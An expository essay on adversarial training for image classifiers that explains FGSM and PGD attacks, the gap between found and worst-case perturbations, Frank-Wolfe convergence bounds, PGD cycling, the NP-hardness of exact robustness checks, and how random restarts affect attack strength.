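# Adversarial Training When the Worst Perturbation Cannot Be Computed: What Can Be Guaranteed for Non-Convex Models

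## The worst perturbation and the one that is found

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model so that its answers stay correct when someone makes small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs. The subject began with image classifiers, which take the pixel values of a picture and return a label. Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered that a neural network that labels ordinary test pictures very accurately will mislabel many of them after a change that a person can barely see or cannot see at all. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a method for making them that takes little computation. They changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image-labelling network, gave a photograph by shifting the pixels by 0.007 on the network's internal scale, which is about the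 smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

How well training on altered pictures protects a network depends heavily on which alterations are used. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained normally mislabelled 89.4% of their adversarial examples. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%, while training on pictures with random noise of the same size reduced it only to 86.2%. Random changes mostly cancel out, so a model trained only on them learns little about the harmful ones.

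Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this remedy into a precise objective. Ordinary training chooses the parameters θ, the adjustable numbers inside the network, to make the average of a loss L(θ, x, y) small. The loss measures how badly the model does on input x when the correct label is y. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker change the input before the loss applies:

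min over θ of E₍x,y₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E₍x,y₎ is the average over labelled inputs, δ is the change to the input, and S is the perturbation set, which contains the changes the attacker may make. S usually contains every δ that changes no pixel by more than ε, and is then called an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. For one input and a fixed model, the inner maximisation looks for the allowed change with the highest loss. A perturbation that achieves this maximum is a best response, and the average loss at best responses is the robust loss. The outer minimisation adjusts θ to reduce the robust loss.

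The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* points out that the maximum is inside the minimum, so the attacker has the advantage of moving second and knowing θ. The objective is attractive because if the loss at the attacker's best response is small for an input, it is small for every allowed change to that input, and no attack within S can succeed there. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, still describe adversarial training as the de facto approach to robustness. But the guarantee holds only for the true maximum, and practical training uses a substitute.

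### Two ways to search

The recipe of Goodfellow and colleagues is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. FGSM keeps only the signs of these rates and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) derives the formula by replacing the loss with its straight-line approximation at x. The predicted gain is the sum, over pixels, of each pixel's change times its slope. Each pixel adds the most to this sum when it moves by ε in the direction of its slope, so the largest predicted gain is ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. FGSM therefore maximizes the straight-line approximation exactly, but whether it maximizes the real loss depends on how straight that loss is across the perturbation set.

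Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes shorter steps and looks again after each:

δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δₜ, y)) )

Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from the clean input or a random point of S. At each step, it computes the gradient at the current point and moves each pixel by α in the direction that increases the loss. (It is called "descent" because optimisers usually minimise.) The operation Π then returns the result to the perturbation set, which for an ℓ∞ ball means limiting each pixel's change to at most ε. FGSM is a single PGD step from the clean input with α = ε. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, using seven PGD steps of size 2.

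For each batch of pictures, training then runs the attack, computes the ordinary gradient in θ at the perturbed pictures and updates θ. Mądry and colleagues use a theorem of Danskin about exact maximisers to justify substituting this gradient for that of the worst-case loss, but neither FGSM nor PGD checks whether it has found an exact maximiser.

### What an attack measures

Write δ* for a best response and δ̂ for the perturbation that an attack returns. The search gap is the difference

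L(θ, x + δ*, y) − L(θ, x + δ̂, y).

The gap can never be negative, because δ̂ is in S and its loss cannot exceed the maximum over S. Any attack, however crude, therefore gives a lower bound on the robust loss. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, study the gap averaged over inputs and call it the model's "obscurity" to the attack. They contrast it with the error in ordinary testing, which can make the estimated loss too high or too low and shrinks with more test data. The gap can only make the estimate too low, and more test data does not correct it.

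For accuracy, the direction of the bound reverses. A model is robust at an input only if it gives the correct label under every allowed perturbation. An attack that finds a wrong label proves that the model is not robust there, but an attack that finds none may have missed one, because it tests only a few of the infinitely many perturbations. Empirical robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still labels correctly under the attack, is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

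One network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered test pictures, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. All three figures under attack are valid upper limits on the network's accuracy under the worst perturbation, but only the lowest is worth quoting. Stopping at seven steps would have overstated that accuracy by at least 4.2 percentage points.

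The overstatement can be much larger. Uesato and colleagues re-examined PixelDefend, a defence that had 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the kind of evaluation its designers had used. Its accuracy fell below 10% under a stronger attack. The accuracy of a denoising defence for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fell from 75% to 0%.

A failed attack is some evidence of robustness if the attack would very probably have succeeded against a vulnerable model, so Zhao's statement that "a single failed attack is not evidence of robustness" is a little too strong. Uesato and colleagues ask whether an evaluation would detect damaging perturbations if they existed. The answer depends on the search gap, which nobody can compute without δ*, so a failed attack proves nothing by itself. Bounding the worst-case loss from above requires a certificate, which is a proof that covers every allowed perturbation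 at once.

Two other mismatches are easy to confuse with the search gap. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) notes that attacks usually maximise a stand-in such as cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct class), although what matters is whether the label is wrong. Even a perfect search for the highest cross-entropy can therefore miss a perturbation that changes the label. With four classes, for example, one perturbation might leave the correct class with probability 0.30 and each rival with about 0.23, so that the cross-entropy is 1.20 but the label is still right. Another might leave the correct class with 0.40 and one rival with 0.60, which changes the label even though the cross-entropy is only 0.92. Uesato and colleagues avoid the problem by searching for the smallest margin, which is the score of the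 correct class minus the highest rival score and is negative when the label is wrong.

The set S can also be too small. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that the changes that should not alter a label generally extend beyond a ball of radius ε, so risk measured over the ball understates the true risk. A search gap of zero would not fix this, because the robust loss covers only the changes in S.

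### The case where one step is enough

For a linear classifier, the search gap is zero. The label y is +1 or −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of w·x + b, where w contains one weight for each pixel. The margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the prediction is right. The usual losses fall as the margin rises, so the worst perturbation is the one that lowers the margin most.

Adding δ changes the margin by y(w·δ), which is a sum of separate terms y·wⱼ·δⱼ. The attacker can make each term as negative as possible without regard to the others, by setting δⱼ to ε in size and opposite in sign to y·wⱼ. The best response is

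δ* = −yε · sign(w)

and the margin falls by exactly ε‖w‖₁. With w = (3, −2), y = +1 and ε = 0.1, for example, the best response is (−0.1, +0.1) and the margin drops by 0.5.

FGSM returns this same perturbation. The gradient of the loss with respect to x is a negative number times y·w, so its sign is −y·sign(w), and one step of size ε gives δ*. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that the damage grows with the number of pixels, because n weights of average size m give ‖w‖₁ = mn, so many tiny changes to the pixels can add up to a large change in the model's output. They trained a logistic regression, a linear model of this kind, to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Because FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly for this model, 99% is the true worst-case error rate at this ε for the digits tested.

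The inner maximisation even drops out of the training objective. With the logistic loss, the robust loss on one input is

ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖₁)),

a formula with no δ in it. Feng and Paudice work with this formula (without the constant b), and their proofs rely on its convexity in the parameters.

### When the loss has more than one peak

The linear case is easy because the loss depends on δ only through w·δ and rises steadily as the margin falls. Concave functions, whose graphs form a single dome, are similar in that any point of a convex set (such as the ℓ∞ ball) from which no allowed direction leads upwards is a highest point of the whole set. The loss of a neural network may lack this property, because the network's non-linear units make the slope of the loss vary within the perturbation set, and the loss can have several peaks of different heights. *Algorithms for Adversarially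 Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the inner maximisation as non-concave for most modern classes of model, and *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex nonconcave minimax problems* (2026) calls it "inherently challenging" for that reason.

The loss's non-concavity in δ is a separate problem from its better-known non-convexity in the parameters θ. Non-convexity in θ means that training may settle on a model worse than the best one available. All neural-network training runs this risk, but one can still measure the ordinary loss of the resulting model. Non-concavity in δ remains after training, when the parameters are fixed, so there is no straightforward way to measure how well the finished model does on its own training objective, the worst-case loss.

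The worst perturbation can sometimes be computed exactly even when the loss is non-convex in the parameters. In a network of several linear layers with no non-linear units between them, for example, the score is still linear in the input, so FGSM is exact for two classes. An exact inner maximum does not make the outer problem easy, however. Feng and Paudice prove that, for any radius ε > 0 and any number of training steps, there is a dataset on which gradient descent on the convex logistic problem remains a fixed distance above the lowest achievable loss.

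A one-dimensional example shows what goes wrong when the inner problem has two peaks. Suppose the input is a single number with clean value 0, and the attacker may add any δ between −1 and 1. For a fixed model, let the loss be piecewise linear in δ, with values 0 at δ = −1, 1 at δ = −0.2, 0 at δ = 0.9, and 3 at δ = 1. The loss has a low, broad peak close to the clean input and a high, narrow one at the edge of the perturbation set.

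| Search | Perturbation returned | Loss | Search gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean input) | 0 | 0.82 | 2.18 |
| FGSM | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| PGD with small steps | −0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Best response | 1 | 3 | 0 |

At the clean input, the loss rises to the left at a rate of about 0.91. FGSM moves the full distance of 1 in that direction, overshoots the nearby peak and ends at a loss of 0, which is lower than where it started. Its straight-line approximation gave about 1.73. PGD does better. With a step size of 0.1, it reaches −0.2 in two steps, where the loss is 1 and a small move in either direction lowers it. The worst-case loss is 3, so PGD falls short by 2. If the model gives a wrong label wherever the loss exceeds 2, an evaluation with PGD would wrongly classify this input as robust.

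Running PGD for longer would not help in the two-peak example, where seven steps and seven thousand steps both end at the lower peak. A common check on an attack is to add steps and see whether the result changes. *From adversarial examples to training robust models* does this for a network trained on MNIST with ε = 0.1. The error rate is 2.83% with twenty steps and 2.86% with forty. This is mildly reassuring, but a search that has stopped improving may have reached only a local maximum.

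In one dimension, a grid of trial points would reveal the second peak. A grid is impractical for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 pixel values and a perturbation set with 2³⁰⁷² corners alone. Whether trained networks have such high, narrow peaks is an empirical question. Mądry and colleagues searched repeatedly from random starting points and reached very similar losses, but they acknowledge that their experiments do not rule out such peaks.

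A guarantee for a model trained in this way must bound how far the loss at the perturbation found can lie below the maximum. It must also establish what training on that perturbation achieves, because an update computed at δ = −0.2 lowers the loss there but may leave the peak at δ = 1 unchanged or even raise it. Finally, it must cover attackers who search differently. An attacker need not start at 0 and move uphill, and one who tries δ = 1 gets the full loss of 3.

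## Why gradient steps promise a local maximum and no more

In the two-peak example, PGD followed the slope of the loss to the lower peak and stopped there. Optimisation theory describes fairly well how quickly such a climb ends and how steep the loss is at the end point, but not how far the loss there falls below the loss at the worst perturbation. Results in complexity theory also make it unlikely that any fast method can find the worst perturbation for every network.

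### Measuring what is left to gain

Here x₀ is the clean input, x = x₀ + δ is the altered input that the search has reached, and f(x) is the loss at x, with the model and label held fixed. The point x is stationary if no allowed direction raises f to first order. If δ were unlimited, the gradient at a stationary point would be zero. With a limit on δ, the gradient can be large even at a maximum. In the two-peak example, the loss has a slope of 30 at the best response, δ = 1, and stops rising there only because the perturbation set ends.

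For this reason *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (2018) replaces the size of the gradient with the Frank-Wolfe gap, which takes its name from an optimisation method that Frank and Wolfe published in 1956:

c(x) = max over z of ⟨z − x, ∇f(x)⟩

Here z ranges over all the altered inputs the attacker may produce, and ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is the largest increase in f that its linear approximation at x predicts for any allowed move. It is never negative, because z = x is allowed, and it is zero exactly when x is stationary. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) introduced the same quantity to adversarial training under the name FOSC, for "first-order stationary condition".

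For an ℓ∞ ball, c has a simple formula. Split the move z − x into (z − x₀) − (x − x₀). The second part is fixed, since the search has already reached x. The best choice for the first part is the FGSM step, ε · sign(∇f(x)), which contributes ε‖∇f(x)‖₁. Hence

c(x) = ε‖∇f(x)‖₁ − ⟨x − x₀, ∇f(x)⟩.

At the clean input the second term is zero, and c equals the predicted gain from a single FGSM step. In general, c is the sum over pixels of ε|gⱼ| − δⱼgⱼ, where gⱼ is the slope for pixel j. No term can be negative, and a term is zero if the slope is zero or if the pixel has already moved the full ε in the direction of its slope. Suppose ε = 0.1, the gradient is (3, −2) and the search has reached δ = (0.1, 0). Then c = 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and all of it comes from the second pixel, which could still move to −0.1. Calculating c takes one gradient, which PGD computes anyway.

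If one rounds the corners of the loss in the two-peak example very slightly, so that the slope exists everywhere and the heights barely change, c takes these values:

| Perturbation δ | Loss | c | Search gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean input) | 0.82 | 0.91 | 2.18 |
| −0.2 (lower peak) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 (valley) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 (best response) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

PGD ends at δ = −0.2, where c is zero and the search gap is 2. The floor of the valley also has c = 0, although its loss is the lowest of any allowed perturbation. A search that climbs would rarely end there, but it would not move if it started there. The point δ = 0.95 is close to the best response and has a higher loss than δ = −0.2, yet its c is the largest in the table. Choosing between these two perturbations by the smaller c would therefore select −0.2, the weaker attack.

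Raising the high peak from 3 to 300 would not change c at −0.2, because c depends only on the gradient at the search's current point. So c alone cannot give an upper bound on the search gap, though it does under further assumptions, such as concavity of the loss over the whole perturbation set. *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022) states more generally that the Frank-Wolfe gap is a local property, unrelated to the distance from the global optimum.

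### How quickly the slope runs out

The Frank-Wolfe method has the clearest guarantee. At each step it computes the gradient and finds the corner of the perturbation set where the straight-line approximation to f is highest, which for an ℓ∞ ball is x₀ + ε · sign(∇f(x)). It then moves a fraction γ of the way from x to that corner. *Convergence Rate of Frank-Wolfe for Non-Convex Objectives* (Lacoste-Julien, 2016) proves how fast c falls when f is differentiable but not necessarily concave. The theorem requires a finite curvature constant C, which limits how far f can depart from its straight-line approximations within the set.

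The proof is short. A move of fraction γ raises the loss by at least γc − γ²C/2, where the first term is the predicted gain and the second allows for curvature. If c is no larger than C, the best choice is γ = c/C, and the loss rises by at least c²/(2C). The total rise over the whole run cannot exceed h₀, the search gap at the starting point. So c cannot stay large for long, and the smallest c among the first t + 1 points is at most

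√(2h₀C / (t + 1)).

Lacoste-Julien's bound, which also covers values of c above C, is max{2h₀, C}/√(t + 1). The argument uses the worst perturbation only to limit total progress. It also holds when the ascent ends at a local maximum lower than the global one, so letting t grow without limit drives c to zero but does not guarantee a smaller search gap.

The constants matter too. If L bounds how fast the gradient changes with distance, then C is at most L times the square of the set's diameter. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) gives the diameter of an ℓ∞ ball in d dimensions as 2ε√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, that is about 3.5, so C can be as large as 12.1L. If L and the starting gap are both 1, values chosen only for illustration, then after seven steps the theorem guarantees only that some point had c below 1.74.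 That is a weak guarantee when the loss can rise by at most 1. Guaranteeing a c of 0.1 takes about 2,400 steps, and each further tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many.

Better analysis is unlikely to improve the 1/√t rate much, since it is optimal according to *The Frank-Wolfe algorithm* (2023). The same work proves a version of the guarantee for a step fraction fixed in advance at 1/√(T + 1), where T is the planned number of steps. That version also applies to the average of c over the run. A faster 1/t rate exists for strongly convex sets, whose boundaries curve everywhere, but *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* notes that this rate does not extend to the ℓ∞ ball, which has flat faces.

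Lacoste-Julien cites a theorem of Ghadimi, Lan and Zhang that gives a similar guarantee for projected gradient steps of size 1/L. The measure of progress is the length of a projected step divided by the step size, and this measure is zero exactly at stationary points. Its smallest value over the first t + 1 points is at most √(2h₀L/(t + 1)).

These theorems all assume that the gradient changes gradually. Most image classifiers violate this assumption because they use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) and so have a kink at zero. The basic guarantees also apply to the best point of the run, which may not be the last, and they require either a step size matched to the curvature or a search for the best step length along each direction.

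### Sign steps that go round in circles

The PGD used in adversarial training meets none of the step-size conditions. The theorem for projected gradient steps applies to steps that use the gradient itself, so they shorten as the slope flattens. PGD for the ℓ∞ ball uses only the signs of the gradient's components and moves every pixel by α, however small the slope. Near a peak, it can therefore overshoot repeatedly, moving back and forth across the top.

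This happens in the two-peak example with a step size of 0.15. From 0 the search moves to −0.15, then over the lower peak to −0.30. The slope there points to the right, so the search returns to −0.15 and alternates between the two points forever, without reaching even the lower peak. The loss is 0.95 at −0.15 and 0.88 at −0.30, and c is 0.77 and 1.63 respectively.

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found such cycles in real networks in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*. Each PGD step depends only on the current point, so a search that returns to an earlier point must repeat the same steps from there. If one ignores rounding and pixels with exactly zero slope, each pixel's perturbation can take only nine values, from −ε to ε, in a run that starts at the clean input with steps of ε/4. The run must therefore repeat itself eventually, but one could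 not predict how soon.

Doldo and colleagues attacked twelve networks from RobustBench, a public collection of models trained for robustness, and allowed up to 1,000 steps per picture. Successful attacks typically needed two or three steps, while failed searches often began cycling long before the limit. The median number of steps before a repeat was between 33 and 88 for eight networks, and 442 and 578 for two others. For the remaining two, both trained on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes), most failed searches used all 1,000 steps without repeating. Stopping at the first repeat cut the total number of steps by up to 96% and left every accuracy figure unchanged.

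All the cycles that Doldo and colleagues observed lay on the boundary of the perturbation set. Their explanation is that the loss often keeps rising beyond the boundary, so the projection keeps the search on a face of the ball while it steps back and forth along that face. If the search stays at one corner because each step would push every pixel past its limit, it has reached a stationary point. In a longer cycle, c is positive at every point, because any pixel that moves has not yet reached its limit in the direction of its slope.

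A repeat proves that this particular run will never succeed, so stopping it saves computation. It gives no evidence about the perturbations that the run did not visit. It also weakens the usual check of adding more steps to an attack. For most of these networks, an attack with 1,000 steps could hardly differ from one with a few hundred, however large the search gap is.

### What the Frank-Wolfe gap showed on CIFAR-10

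Wang and colleagues used c to study how well the inner search works in practice. They trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ten PGD steps of size ε/4, at ε = 8/255, and attacked its test images in the same way. They sorted the perturbed images into twenty groups by their value of c, from 0 to 0.1. Groups with lower c had higher average loss and lower accuracy, and both relations were close to linear. They also followed the attack step by step on twenty randomly chosen images. On all of them c fell towards zero, while the loss levelled off at widely different values.

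One reason Wang and colleagues prefer c to the loss as a measure of an attack's strength is that c approaches the same value on every picture. The search gap, however, depends on how high the loss gets. A loss that levels off at 0.5 on one picture and at 3 on another may be the highest possible on both or on neither, and c would be near zero in either case.

They next compared networks trained with different attacks. With twenty steps per attack and step sizes from ε down to ε/8, steps of ε/2 or ε/4 produced the most robust networks. In the last epoch (the last pass through the training data), the perturbations used to train these networks had values of c more concentrated near zero. The losses in that epoch were almost the same for every step size, so c distinguished the more robust networks better than the loss did. Varying the number of steps from 10 to 40, at a step size of ε/6, had little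 effect on the robustness or the distribution of c.

The relation holds only late in training. The values of c were much lower at epoch 10 of 120 than at epochs 60 and 100, so the search came closest to stationary points at the stage when this seemed to help least. When Wang and colleagues used FGSM instead of PGD for the first 20 epochs, the final network was more robust, and the share of late training perturbations with c below 0.1 rose from under 30% to over 35%. With ordinary PGD training, then, more than two thirds of the late perturbations still had a predicted gain of over 0.1 available, so the search had stopped short of even a stationary point.

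They built a training method on this finding. It ends each attack once c falls below a threshold, which starts at 0.5 and declines to zero by epoch 100, so the network meets weak attacks first and strong ones later. The gains depend on the attack that measures them:

| Attack on the eight-layer network | Standard training | Threshold on c |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 44.39% | 48.06% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 40.02% | 42.40% |
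| Carlini–Wagner loss, 30 steps | 36.33% | 37.26% |

The advantage shrank from 3.7 percentage points to 0.9 as the attack got stronger. It also shrank on a larger network, where the new method beat the network of Mądry and colleagues by 2.9 points under twenty-step PGD and by 0.5 under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Some of the improvement may be real robustness, but the accuracies measured under these attacks are only upper limits on true robust accuracy.

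None of these correlations bounds the search gap, because nobody measured it. Wang and colleagues compared c with the loss at the perturbations their attack had found. These two should be related whenever an attack is approaching any peak, because the loss rises as the remaining slope shrinks. In the two-peak example, PGD with steps of 0.1 raises the loss from 0.82 to 1 while c falls from 0.91 to zero. The correlation within that run is very strong, but the attack still misses two thirds of the worst-case loss.

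A small c can also come from a small gradient alone. Suppose a two-class network labels an input correctly with a margin of 2 between the scores, and all its scores are then multiplied by ten. Every label stays the same, so the same perturbations still change the labels. But the network now gives the correct label a probability close to 1, which makes the cross-entropy loss almost flat, and c at the clean input falls by a factor of nearly six million. An attack on the rescaled network could therefore report an excellent value of c before taking a step. This is a simple case of gradient masking, where gradients become useless for finding damaging perturbations that still exist.

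A large c is more informative. When c is at most C, the inequality in Lacoste-Julien's proof implies that one well-chosen step from x would raise the loss by at least c²/(2C), so the search gap must be at least that large. The Frank-Wolfe gap can therefore show that a search is unfinished if one can bound the curvature, but it cannot show that the search is complete.

### Satisfiability inside a network

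Gradient methods use only the slope around one point, but there is strong evidence that no other algorithm can always find the best response quickly either. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions and produces an output that meets others. NP is the class of problems for which a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and an NP-complete problem is one in NP that is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture P ≠ NP, which implies that no algorithm solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

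The argument turns a logical formula into a network. In the problem called 3-SAT, one has to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds, where a clause joins three variables or their negations by "or". An example is (x₁ or not x₂ or x₃). Katz and colleagues give the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and build the logic from small pieces:

- The negation of x is 1 − x.
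- A clause with inputs q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which takes one ReLU. It equals 0 if all three inputs are 0, and exactly 1 if one or more of them is 1.
- The last node adds up the n clauses. Its value is n exactly when every clause holds.

The final node can then reach n exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast algorithm for checking whether it can reach n would give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, and so for every problem in NP.

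But the inputs to a network can take any value between 0 and 1, and the construction has to exclude the values in between. Setting every variable to 0.5 makes each clause add up to 1.5, so the final node reaches n even for a formula that has no solution. For each input, Katz and colleagues add the expression max(0, η − x) + max(0, x − 1 + η), where η is a very small number, and require its value to lie between 0 and η. This doesn't exclude x = 0.5, where the expression is 0. Requiring the expression to equal η would work, since that happens only at x = 0 and x = 1.

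Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in both halves of the published proof, so the theorem stands. One half must show that a "yes" answer always has a short proof. Katz and colleagues proposed the input itself as that short proof, but did not show that some suitable input can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead record whether each ReLU is on or off. Once these states are fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming quickly finds a suitable input if there is one. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, trying every combination of states solves the problem in polynomial time. Without such a limit, the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

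The range from 0 to 1 in each input is an ℓ∞ ball with centre 0.5 and radius 0.5, so this result is close to one about adversarial examples. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved directly that, given a ReLU classifier, an input and a radius, it is NP-complete to decide whether some perturbation within the ℓ∞ ball changes the label. They assume that inputs have a fixed size and precision, as image files do. The sign of the smallest margin over the ball answers the same question, so computing that margin, which is one version of the inner maximisation, is also NP-hard. Therefore, if P ≠ NP, PGD from a fixed starting point, with any number of steps that is polynomial in the size of the network, must fail to find a damaging perturbation on some networks where one exists.

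The opposite question, whether an input is robust, is coNP-complete. A successful perturbation is a short proof that an input is not robust, and anyone can check it by running the network once. Every robust input can have a short proof of robustness only if NP and coNP are the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt.

### Approximate answers and robust parameters

Many NP-hard problems have fast algorithms that come within a guaranteed factor of the best answer. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves a limit on such guarantees for the smallest adversarial distortion, r₀, the size of the smallest change that alters the label. If an algorithm certifies that no change smaller than r alters the label, the ratio r₀/r measures how much it underestimates robustness. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee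 a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n for networks with n neurons, where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. The theorem concerns the trend for large n, not any particular size, but it implies that no fixed factor can be guaranteed either.

The proof starts from set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list, which is known to be hard to approximate within this factor. It applies to ℓ1 distortion, which sums the changes to all pixels, and the ℓ∞ case needs a separate proof. The theorem concerns the distance to the nearest label change, while the search gap is a difference in loss at a fixed radius, so the theorem does not directly limit how well a fast algorithm could approximate the highest loss.

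In the worst case, finding a robust network is even harder than attacking one, assuming the standard conjecture that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. Marro and Lombardi studied the problem of deciding whether a ReLU network has any valid parameters that make it robust at one given input. They proved that this problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems solvable in nondeterministic polynomial time with the help of a device that answers any NP question in a single step. Robust training has to find parameters for which every perturbation fails, so checking each candidate means solving the attack problem of whether any perturbation succeeds.

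A network that gives every input the same label is robust but useless, so the training problem is meaningful only if it limits the parameters. Marro and Lombardi include a quickly checkable rule for which parameter settings are valid, and they make no assumption about accuracy on clean inputs.

They suggest that this asymmetry helps explain why attackers have broken so many published defences. It may contribute, but the theorem is about the worst case, and several of those failures have a more ordinary explanation. PixelDefend's designers, for example, had tested it with a weak search, and Uesato and colleagues broke it with a better one. That could have happened even if robust training were no harder than NP.

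### How hard are trained networks?

The networks in these proofs encode logical formulas, and training on photographs would not produce them. Marro and Lombardi say they chose their networks without regard to how likely they are to arise. They add that average-case results would need assumptions about the training data and are still very difficult to prove. They also mention families of classifiers for which the problem is easier. For example, Awasthi and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm for classifiers defined by the sign of a quadratic polynomial. The algorithm either finds an adversarial example or proves that there is none.

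Practical solvers also often do much better than the worst case. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off states, far too many to try. Katz and colleagues nevertheless proved properties of prototype networks of that size for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, because their solver could ignore most of the ReLUs during the search. The solver was still slow, and Weng and colleagues put the time for a single input at up to a few hours.

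De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, reports that verifiers still fail to certify adversarially trained image classifiers in a reasonable time, despite years of progress in algorithms and hardware. This does not mean that the attacks are weak, because even if PGD finds the worst perturbation in its first ten steps, the verifier still has to rule out everything else in the ball. On small networks, where exact answers are available, Marro and Lombardi found that a pool of ordinary attacks came within a few per cent of the true smallest distortion on average.

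## Random restarts, multiple starting points and stronger searches

PGD misses the best response in the two-peak example because it starts at the clean input, where the slope leads to the lower peak. The simplest remedy is to add random restarts, which run the attack again from new random points in the perturbation set, and keep the result with the highest loss across all runs. Extra restarts cannot weaken the attack, and how much they strengthen it depends on p, the probability that one run from a random start ends at the best response.

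### How many starts are enough?

In the two-peak example, the loss rises towards the high peak only from points between 0.9 and 1. This stretch has length 0.1 and the whole perturbation set has length 2, so a run with small steps from a uniformly random start succeeds with p = 5%. The probability that R independent starts all miss is

(1 − p)ᴿ.

If each independent random start has a probability p = 0.05 of reaching the high peak in the loss, ten starts miss it about 60% of the time, and a search needs 59 starts for a 95% chance of finding it. When p is small, a 95% chance requires about 3/p starts.

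Nobody knows p for a real network and picture, but we can calculate which values a given number of starts would cover. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, using 20 PGD steps and three random starts. Three starts give 95% confidence of finding the best response only if p is at least 63%. If p were 5%, all three would miss it 86% of the time.

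In high dimensions p can be far smaller than 5%. Suppose a run reaches the highest peak only if its starting point has the right sign in each of 20 particular pixels. Then p is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, and 95% confidence takes about 3.1 million starts. Twenty pixel values are less than 1% of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 picture, and each additional one that must start with the right sign doubles the number of starts needed. In many pixels the gradient may lead the right way from any start, so only the pixels where the start decides the outcome count, and their number is also unknown.

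Instead of using random starts, an attacker could cover the perturbation set with trial points. Suppose the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, where the distance between two perturbations is the largest difference in any one pixel. If every allowed perturbation lies within r of some trial point, the highest loss among the trial points is within Lr of the maximum, so the search gap is at most Lr. In the two-peak example, the steepest slope is 30, so 100 evenly spaced points with r = 0.01 guarantee a gap of at most 0.3.

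The number of trial points needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, d. Each point covers a cube with sides of 2r, and the perturbation set is a cube with sides of 2ε, so by volume, covering the set takes at least (ε/r)ᵈ points. With the spacing of the two-peak example, 20 pixels need 10⁴⁰ points. A CIFAR-10 picture would need more than 10¹⁴⁰ points even if each one covered nine tenths of the set's width in every pixel.

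### A hundred thousand starts

An experiment by Mądry and colleagues suggested that, despite this arithmetic, the starting point hardly matters in practice. They took five pictures from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, and ran PGD on each from 100,000 uniformly random points of the ℓ∞ ball until the loss stopped rising, using both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks. For every picture and network, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers.

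The runs reached different local maxima. The final points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the directions to them were nearly at right angles. Along the line between two of these maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from these results that a first-order adversary, meaning an attack that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, will not find significantly higher maxima than PGD does. Isolated higher maxima may exist, provided that gradient methods rarely find them. If so, training a network to withstand PGD would protect it against every first-order attack. They compare this with cryptography, which aims to stop attackers with a realistic amount of computing time rather than every conceivable attacker.

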